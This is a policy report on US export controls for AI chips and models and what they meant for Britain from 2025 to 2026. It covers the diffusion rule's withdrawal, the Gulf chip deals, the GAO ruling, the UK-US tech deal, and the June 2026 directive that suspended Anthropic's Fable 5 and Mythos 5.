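BIS also issued three guidance documents the same day, covering the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the possible consequences of letting Chinese companies train or run AI models on American chips, and ways to spot diversion. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the result as more diligence for companies in exchange for freer collaboration with countries that the rule would have limited. A British cloud company that rented H100s to foreign customers therefore did not need the rule's certification, but still had to consider who those customers were.

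### The chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Trump was in Saudi Arabia when BIS made its announcement. The same day, Nvidia said it would supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand of its most advanced chips over five years. The first 18,000 would be GB300s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100.

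The agreement with the United Arab Emirates was larger. On 15 May the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, starting in 2025. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

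These numbers were far above what the diffusion rule would have allowed under ordinary licences. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 500,000 of them equal more than a million H100s. The rule's national quota was about 50,000 H100s over three years. Humain's first 18,000 chips alone would have used most or all of Saudi Arabia's quota.

Approved companies had allowances separate from the national quota, though, so the quota is not the fairest comparison for the Emirates. As a national validated end user, G42 could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026. Its share under the preliminary agreement would have been 100,000 Blackwell chips a year, equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and more than 400,000 by the end of 2026. BIS might also have refused to approve G42, whose earlier links with Chinese companies had worried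 American officials.

Both countries still needed licences under the October 2023 controls, and the chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025, Commerce authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain.

The agreements weakened an advantage over the Gulf that Tier 1 status had offered Britain. Under the diffusion rule, a developer who wanted a cluster of several hundred thousand chips outside the United States would have had a strong legal reason to choose Britain over Abu Dhabi. After May 2025, Abu Dhabi had a political commitment to supply chips on that scale, as well as plentiful energy and a government with money to invest. Britain's one remaining legal advantage was that British-owned buyers did not face the Gulf's licensing process.

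Britain lost its entire advantage over Switzerland, Poland and other countries outside the 2023 controls. Their companies could again buy H100s on the same terms as British ones, as they could in 2024. In the Gulf agreements, governments negotiated a large supply of chips in return for investment. This was new, and Britain had nothing comparable at the time.

### A rule that stayed on the books

To repeal the diffusion rule, BIS had to publish another rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A press release was not enough, and the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS published its repeal. The web version of the May announcement said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said that it had "initiated" one.

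Tier 1 therefore remained in the code, which in April 2026 still contained the list of 19 places, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. BIS, however, acted as if these provisions had been removed. Swiss companies did not have to obey the quota, and British companies could not rely on the parts of the rule that might have helped them, such as universal validated end user status.

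If an American company had shipped 1,000 H100s to a British-owned company in Manchester in June 2025 without a licence or a signed certification, it would have broken the law as the rule was written, because it had not met the conditions of the exception. Under its own policy, however, BIS would not have pursued the seller. If the Manchester company had then sold some of the chips to a Swiss buyer without authorisation, that sale would also have been illegal, and BIS would not have pursued it either.

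The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to treat the unenforced rule as a risk to manage. The government generally has five years to bring a case under the 2018 Act, so a future administration could try to penalise sales made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. Another provision, General Prohibition Ten, forbids companies to resell, use or service an item they know was supplied in breach of the export rules. In theory, that could apply to British owners of the chips as well as American sellers.

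British companies probably faced little practical danger. They could have argued that they relied on an official announcement, and most direct sales to them would have qualified for the exception if someone had completed the paperwork. Still, their protection was a policy that BIS could change without amending the regulations.

### The Government Accountability Office decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, challenged the arrangement on 19 November 2025. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the rescission announced in the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996.

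That Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. The Act defines a rule broadly, covering most agency statements that apply in future and set out law or policy, whatever the agency calls them. It exempts rules about particular parties, rules about an agency's own management and staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations.

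Commerce replied in January 2026 that the press release was not a rule. It argued that the announcement only began the repeal process, and that the instruction to staff informed the public how BIS would use its enforcement discretion. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

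GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026 and treated the planned repeal separately from the refusal to enforce. It agreed with Commerce about the repeal, because BIS had taken none of the formal steps needed to rescind the rule and Congress did not yet have a final action to review.

GAO reached the opposite conclusion about the refusal to enforce. Commerce had given its staff a definite instruction that covered every company subject to the rule. It was not seeking comments on a draft or following any other process that might change the instruction. GAO also rejected the court test, because that test determines when a private party can sue an agency, while the Congressional Review Act lets Congress oversee agencies.

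The hardest question was whether the policy was merely procedural. Commerce cited two earlier GAO decisions in support, one on a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, and the other on the end of a programme that sent some migrants to Mexico to await their hearings. In both, GAO had found that the government changed how it applied the law without changing anyone's underlying rights or duties.

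Commerce had a reasonable argument. GAO itself said that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, so exporters' duties had not changed on paper. GAO answered that the policy applied to everyone and set aside an entire body of duties and exceptions. It compared the case to its January 2026 decision that a regulator needed to submit an announcement ending a reporting requirement for credit unions.

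GAO contrasted this with a 2023 programme that temporarily spared student borrowers the penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept building up, and the penalties were due to return after 12 months. BIS had set no date for enforcing the diffusion rule again. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the policy as an internal matter.

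GAO therefore concluded that the refusal to enforce was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress and GAO before it could take effect. According to Pillsbury, BIS had not done so.

The decision had little practical effect, because GAO can give a legal opinion but cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May (*U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*). Congress treats such printing as a substitute for submission by the agency. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that members can then introduce a resolution to overturn the action. Congress first enacted such a resolution by this route in 2018.

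A successful resolution would have cancelled the policy and barred BIS from adopting a substantially similar one. But it needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. BIS kept the policy. If Congress had overturned it, the certification requirement would have applied to British buyers again, and the quotas to Tier 2 buyers.

### Confusion over Chinese-owned buyers

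The gap between the regulations and the policy caused more trouble at the end of May 2026, when it was unclear whether BIS had also stopped requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. This mattered in Britain, where such companies were the main group that had needed a licence for H100s before 2025.

BIS said that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new worldwide licence requirement, but it did not say whether it would still enforce the 2023 headquarters test for top-class chips. This was unclear because the diffusion rule had moved that test from a separate section of the regulations into the one containing the new requirement.

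An anonymous memo dated 29 May argued that it had. Two days later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement for these buyers still applied worldwide. Enforcement depended on who owned the buyer. A seller needed a licence to ship an H100 to a Chinese-owned company in London, but BIS would not enforce the same regulation against a shipment to a British-owned company there. Data centre operators acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had.

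Officials still disagreed about whether such sales had been legal during the preceding year. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some believed they had been legal until the guidance came out. BIS maintained that they had always been illegal without a licence. Nvidia said that its partners had acted as if no loophole existed. Some companies had applied for licences to ship to Alibaba in Malaysia.

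Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. An industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but Hawkins found it unclear whether any sales had occurred.

In a letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 17 July, Warren argued that a second gap remained. A separate rule of January 2025 requires chip factories such as TSMC to presume that advanced chips need a licence unless they have checked the customer. BIS had written it after an intermediary ordered chips, potentially millions of them, from TSMC for Huawei. Warren said this rule imposes no licence requirement of its own and depended on the worldwide requirement in the diffusion rule. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a factory might be free to make chips for a front company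 in a third country. BIS denied that this gap existed, but its guidance in May and June had not addressed it.

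## Britain's chip supply and its technology agreement with Washington after the withdrawal

After May 2025, British-owned companies could in practice buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, and the British government wanted them to buy many. In September 2025 the government signed a technology agreement with Washington, and American companies promised to spend billions on British data centres. Within seven months the United States had suspended the agreement and OpenAI had paused its main British project. US export controls do not appear to have caused either setback.

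### What Britain planned to build

Ministers launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the entrepreneur and government adviser Matt Clifford, on the day BIS announced the diffusion rule. They accepted his main target for public computing, which was to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for British researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. For private computing, he recommended AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning decisions and help with electricity.

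The largest machine in the AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Twenty such machines would need about 110,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and faster. The ordinary quota for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 H100s, so Britain would have struggled to meet the target in Tier 2.

The chips would have to come mainly from American designers. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and Dawn, an older machine in Cambridge, runs on Intel chips. Britain had no domestic supplier that could replace them on this scale. By June 2026 the government was counting on more than £1 billion of public money for the AI Research Resource and £28 billion of private investment in the growth zones, according to its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026).

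### What the Tech Prosperity Deal contains

The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives the full text.

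The agreement mentions chips once, in a passage where the two governments say they intend to promote American and British AI exports, offering "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". That passage is about selling to customers and does not guarantee Britain a supply. The governments also intended to work together on building AI infrastructure and to help researchers get access to computing power. They planned joint research programmes that could use time on each country's public AI computers. The agreement does not mention export controls, set a number of chips or commit the governments to consult each other before introducing new restrictions.

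The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. Cooperation has to comply with each country's laws, so US export law applies as before. Either government can leave by giving notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, the memorandum ends 180 days after the notice.

The technology agreement also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement Britain and the United States reached in May 2025. The governments did not define substantive progress, so Washington could withhold cooperation on AI if it was unhappy with Britain's record on, say, food standards.

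Tier 1 status was more concrete than the technology agreement because sellers could rely on it to ship chips without a licence. The preliminary US agreement with the United Arab Emirates was also more specific about supply, giving a figure of 500,000 chips a year. But the Emirates needed US licences and British-owned buyers did not, so Britain had less reason to negotiate a quantity. Britain would have gained more from a US promise not to impose a licence requirement later, or at least to give warning. It is not publicly known whether British negotiators asked for one.

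### The companies' pledges

The companies announced their plans on 16 September, two days before the signing. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* put the total at more than £31 billion. Four of the pledges came with chip numbers or were tied to a site that had them:

| Company | Pledge | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with partners | Up to £11 billion of investment in data centres | Up to 120,000 |
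| Nscale, a British data centre company | Several sites, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia | Up to 58,640, part of Nvidia's total |
| Microsoft | £22 billion over four years, including running costs | More than 23,000, at Nscale's site in Loughton, Essex |
| OpenAI | Stargate UK, with Nscale and Nvidia | Up to 8,000 at first and perhaps 31,000 later, at Nscale's sites |

These numbers overlap and cannot be added together. Nscale (2025) planned 23,040 chips at Loughton for Microsoft, up to 31,000 for Stargate UK and 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia:

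23,040 + 31,000 + 4,600 = 58,640

Nscale's total therefore assumed that Stargate UK would reach its maximum size. But OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) only that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to grow to 31,000 over time. More than half of Nscale's total, and about a quarter of Nvidia's, depended on capacity that OpenAI had not committed to use.

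Nvidia (2025) said that it and its partners would build and operate the data centres by the end of 2026, but Nscale did not expect the Loughton chips until the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia named the cloud company CoreWeave as another partner, with a site in Scotland, but gave no breakdown of the roughly 60,000 chips outside Nscale's share.

Even so, the plans were large. Nvidia was offering Blackwell chips, and 120,000 of them have more computing power than 240,000 H100s, which is nearly five times the three-year quota for a Tier 2 country. The companies made these pledges four months after the Trump administration announced the end of Tier 1, so Britain did not need the status to attract them. It might have attracted more if the caps on chip exports to the Gulf had stayed, but there is no way to tell.

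Nscale stood to gain from the withdrawal. It planned to install 300,000 chips worldwide, including some in Portugal, which BIS had put in Tier 2. If Nscale had held universal validated end user status under the diffusion rule, it could have put no more than 7% of that computing power in Portugal, or about 21,000 chips. Without the rule, it needed no US approval to build there.

### The trade dispute and the suspension

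In August 2025, before the deal, Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with higher tariffs and export restrictions on "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. Britain was an obvious target because its digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users.

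BIS would have had to write a new rule to carry out the threat against Britain, because the diffusion rule exempted most sales to British buyers. But BIS could have acted without warning, and Tier 1 status would not have stopped it from taking Britain off the list. Three weeks after the threat, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the tax still in place.

The United States suspended the deal in December. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* cited a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food safety restrictions. According to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), the Financial Times and Reuters gave a similar account but also listed rules on industrial goods. Gale wrote in *Washington suspends tech deal with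 UK* (2025) that observers saw the suspension as a sign of Trump's frustration with talks on a wider trade deal. None of these accounts mentions a complaint about Britain's handling of American chips.

In its statement on the suspension, the US invoked Section III of the deal, which contains the trade condition. The US could therefore stop work without giving notice that it was leaving the deal. It could also cite slow progress on the May tariff agreement. The two sides had settled a framework for pharmaceuticals earlier in December, but talks on steel had stalled. The British government said it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

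The suspension put joint research and shared computing time on hold. It did not change Britain's legal access to chips, because the deal had never granted any, and the companies' investments did not legally depend on the deal. It mattered to chip buyers as a warning that American officials were willing to withhold technology cooperation from a close ally to win concessions on unrelated trade matters.

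The two governments had only partly revived the deal by late October 2026, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Financial Times had reported in February that talks had restarted, but the governments still disagreed over the digital tax and online safety. In April, Trump threatened Britain by name with a "big tariff" over the tax, according to *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (Coates, 2026). *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that by August his administration was threatening a 100% tariff and insisting that this was "not a bluff".

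Before taking office, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had suggested that he would be less accommodating to technology companies than his predecessor, Keir Starmer. But in August his government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Politico reported that ministers would replace it once an international solution was in place, rather than scrap it outright.

Some ministers still thought well of the deal. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

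### Which data centres went ahead

Some of Britain's new computing capacity arrived as planned. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, two months after Washington withdrew the diffusion rule, and Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, that September. By June 2026 the government also listed Zenith, a new machine in Cambridge, among its national supercomputers. Nscale's two largest projects, meant to hold up to 54,000 chips between them, both had problems.

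OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It had hoped to start using the first 8,000 chips in the first quarter of that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* identified copyright as the main regulatory concern. The affected sites were in the growth zone in north-east England.

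This may not have been the whole explanation. British electricity was already expensive, and the copyright dispute already under way, when OpenAI announced the project. OpenAI's finances had since become more pressing, and Bloomberg reported that the company was cutting back ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the decision. OpenAI had not formally cancelled the project and said it was still exploring it.

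The Loughton data centre had Microsoft as a customer. Planning officers, residents and the local council objected to the project, but the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council in support, BTW Media reported. He described the project as important to Britain's technology partnership with the United States. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* reported that Nscale also changed the design to take Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and then expected to open in the second quarter of 2027.

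Nscale had planning permission for its Essex data centre, which needed 90 megawatts of power. But in July 2026 The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* reported that National Grid could not connect the site in time. According to Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026), Nscale could wait, and perhaps pay penalties to customers who had already reserved capacity, or generate power on site until the connection was ready. Pratty (2026), in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reported that Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company, about generating power on site.

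Other developers faced similar problems. Pratty called limited grid capacity a major bottleneck across the country, and Edinburgh's council announced plans for a moratorium on new data centres. Tier 1 status would not have helped with these problems.

### Whether US licensing held up any chips

The explanations for the delays at Loughton and Stargate UK involve power, planning, redesign, regulation and money, but not US export licences. Licensing is also an unlikely cause, because Nscale is British, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for sales to such companies in Britain. Nscale's switch to Vera Rubin suggests it expected to get Nvidia's latest chips without difficulty.

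US licensing may still have delayed shipments to Britain after May 2025. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and a company waiting for a licence has little reason to publicise the delay. The most likely cases would involve British subsidiaries of Chinese groups, whose applications BIS could have refused without announcing it. But those subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, so a refusal would not show that Britain lost anything when the diffusion rule was withdrawn.

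Washington could also reduce Britain's supply of computing power without export controls. On 20 November 2026, the day after BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). His one example was a company that wanted to build in Finland.

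Trump did not mention an exemption for allies, and the White House had not turned his remark about a tax into policy. If it did, the tax could affect Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave in Britain. British companies could still buy chips but might have fewer American partners to share the cost. The diffusion rule would also have limited American companies' expansion abroad, but it would have let them keep up to half of their computing power in Britain and other Tier 1 countries.

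### The AI Hardware Plan

The British government acknowledged the country's dependence on foreign chips in the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which it published on 8 June 2026. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that Britain could "remain dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere" or build up its own capabilities, and that the government had chosen to build. But she ruled out copying every part of the global supply chain and said Britain would keep working with established foreign suppliers.

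The government wanted British companies to become strong in a few areas, including chips for inference (running trained models) and photonics (using light to move or process data). It saw an opening because buyers were starting to use more specialised chips alongside general-purpose ones such as Nvidia's. If a British company made a component that others needed, Britain might also gain some bargaining power. Arm, based in Cambridge, already supplies processor designs that Nvidia uses in its Grace Blackwell systems.

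The government put the plan's value at over £1.1 billion, from public and private sources. Most of it falls under four headings:

- £750 million for a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which will combine several kinds of chip
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a fund that invests in hardware companies, led by the American firm Playground Global
- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
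- £80 million for training engineers and researchers.

A further £18 million goes to research on hardware security. The government also intends to support chip companies through its separate £500 million Sovereign AI Fund.

The supercomputer budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. The government will spend £150 million of that through an advance market commitment, a promise to buy new inference chips if companies can produce them. This would give a young British company a first large customer, which is often harder to find than a research grant. But the government presented the money as an opportunity for hardware companies generally, so foreign suppliers may win some of it.

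The plan is unlikely to reduce Britain's dependence much in the next few years. The £400 million is less than 4% of the £11 billion that Nvidia and its partners pledged for British data centres. The government expected building competitive hardware companies to take many years, and acknowledged that only a few places can manufacture the most advanced chips. British designers will still have to use factories abroad.

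A chip designed in Britain can also fall under US export law through the foreign direct product rule. Under the diffusion rule, a powerful British-designed chip made in Taiwan could have needed a US licence or exception even to be shipped to a buyer in Britain. More British chip companies would give buyers a wider choice and might give ministers more influence in Washington, but Britain's supply would still be subject to US jurisdiction.

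## June 2026: Britain loses access to two American AI models

On 12 June 2026, four days after the British government published its AI Hardware Plan, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, so Britain lost access to two of the world's most advanced AI models. Commerce issued the directive without restricting any chips or changing any regulation, and lifted it on 30 June.

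### The shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

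The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic thought the evidence showed only a narrow weakness and did not justify recalling the model, but it complied. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, which was based on a copy of the letter.

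The directive applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. American users were exempt, but they lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available, so British customers could still use older versions of Claude.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain suddenly lost tools they had built around Fable 5. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. British commentators worried more that access might be blocked again. Key (2026) argued in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that frequent blocks would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind.

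Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, drew a similar lesson and wanted Britain to build more AI capability of its own. He said the most advanced AI in the world had been cut off for everyone in Britain "by a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

Several news outlets reported that Downing Street spent the weekend after the shutdown lobbying Washington to restore British access. Ingham quoted an unnamed person with knowledge of the talks, who said there was "an effort to seek an exemption". The Telegraph reported that a source said Britain had "zero chance" of succeeding. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* and The Next Web both repeated the Telegraph's report, so all three rely on the same source for that phrase.

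A New York Post story, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), said that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had requested a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies. A Trump administration official told the paper that it would be "completely illogical" to exempt any country, even a G7 ally.

Britain got no exemption, and its government reportedly denied asking for one. The accounts that say it did ask all rely on unnamed people, and no letter or record of the talks appears to be public, so it is unclear which version is right. They may differ over what counts as asking, since officials could have pressed Washington to restore access without formally proposing special treatment for Britain.

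Britain's technology agreement with the United States gave it no formal way to object.

Other allies also wanted access. On 16 June, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). A source quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said the partners could be countries or companies. If the scheme admitted countries, British organisations might all qualify together, as they had under Tier 1, but if it admitted companies, each would need Washington's approval.

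### Partial authorisation and the end of the directive

The White House softened its tone within days. On 19 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and signalled that he might ease the restrictions, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, so the public in America and Britain still could not use either model.

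No British organisation seems to have been on the list. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the approved organisations as all American, and Anthropic called them a set of US organisations. But some British citizens could have regained access through their jobs, because the letter also covered foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic.

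In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had already trained a new filter to block the technique that had prompted the directive. On 1 July, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. The British public therefore lost and regained access to the model at the same times as the American public.

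It was less clear when foreign users would get access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners, but gave no date for British ones. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Ending the licence requirement removed the legal barrier, but Anthropic still consulted the US government about who should have the model.

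### Why one letter was enough

The June 2026 directive was an "is informed" letter. Under the export regulations, BIS can use such a letter to require a company to get a licence for particular transactions that would otherwise need none. The requirement applies once BIS has told the company. BIS does not have to publish a rule, collect comments or add anything to the control list.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said they did not have to approve a letter of this kind (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the government had itself assessed the models' risks.

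Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

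Neither ground required Commerce to treat all foreigners alike. Ordinary chip controls use lists of countries, and Britain is on lists that get favorable treatment. Officials set the scope of a letter to a single company, and Lutnick chose to cover every foreign person. Commerce would have had to write any exemption for allies into the letter.

Officials may have worried that China could get access through a customer in a friendly country. Semafor reported that the US was concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea was also in Tier 1, so officials were evidently concerned about some companies even when they were based in Tier 1 countries.

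The legal basis was open to challenge. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the section on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person.

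An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had applied the same standard to other developers' models (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

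These objections were little help to British users in June, because Anthropic obeyed the directive the same evening. It disagreed with the directive, but ignoring it would have risked prosecution. Even if a court had later ruled the directive unlawful, British customers would have been without the models in the meantime.

### Would Tier 1 have protected British users?

Britain still formally had Tier 1 status when it lost access to the models, but BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule. If it had been, the effect of that status would have depended on whether a British user wanted to use the models remotely or hold their weights.

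Almost all British users wanted remote access, which the diffusion rule did not restrict in any country. Tier 1 status therefore gave them no special right to use Fable 5.

Tier 1 status mattered for model weights because Anthropic could have used a licence exception, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization, to place a copy of Fable 5 in a British data centre. But that exception lifted only the diffusion rule's own requirement. The June 2026 directive imposed a separate requirement under a part of the regulations covering dangerous users and uses, and companies generally cannot use ordinary licence exceptions to avoid such requirements.

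The table compares three cases, assuming that the models were above the diffusion rule's computing threshold and that BIS was enforcing the rule.

| Case | Diffusion rule alone | After the directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A British company uses Fable 5 over the internet | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Anthropic sends the weights to a British company's data centre | No licence needed if the conditions of the exception are met | Licence needed |
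| A permanent British employee of Anthropic works with the weights in the United States | No licence needed | Licence needed until 26 June |

A British company that already held the weights could perhaps have kept running its copy until Commerce sent it a letter of its own, because Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic. This would not have depended on Tier 1 status. BIS was not enforcing the weights control, so in practice Anthropic could have sent the weights to Britain before 12 June without using the exception. However, developers of closed models rarely give customers the weights.

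Even an explicit exemption for Tier 1 countries might not have kept Fable 5 available in Britain. The directive exempted Americans, but they still lost the model because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Anthropic would have had the same difficulty identifying British users.

An exemption for named organisations, which Lutnick granted on 26 June, was easier to apply because Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos 5. If BIS had been enforcing the diffusion rule, officials would have had a list of trusted countries and might have chosen approved organisations from all 19. But they could still have left Britain out, and City AM reported that their original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely. A British exemption would have worked against that aim.

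Tier 1 status would therefore almost certainly not have prevented the loss of access on 12 June. At best, it might have helped some British organisations get Mythos 5 back sooner.

### An emergency measure or a verdict on allies?

The episode can be seen as an emergency measure that the US soon corrected. Officials believed they had found a security problem, stopped access while they examined it, and lifted the controls after 18 days. This explains why Americans lost the models too and why the public in every country got Fable 5 back at the same time. City AM's sources had expected any reversal to apply worldwide, and for Fable 5 it did. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Washington was punishing Britain or using the models to win trade concessions, as it had when it suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal.

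But that account does not explain why Commerce approved only American organisations on 26 June. If the remaining concern was careless or hostile users, a British bank or government agency could have been as safe a customer as an American company. The US also kept the power to cut off access again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate with the government before release.

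Others took the shutdown as proof that allied status counts for little. Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British start-ups, called it a wake-up call in *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*. According to Fortune (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify. Axios concluded that the US would treat its allies as trusted partners only in some cases.

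This better explains the directive's worldwide scope and the American list. It is less convincing for Fable 5, because Americans lost access too, which a country's rank can hardly explain. It also leaves out the G7 talks, where allies could at least argue for access, a chance other countries did not get. The evidence that rank counted for little is therefore strongest for Mythos 5, which far fewer people used but which mattered more to national cybersecurity.

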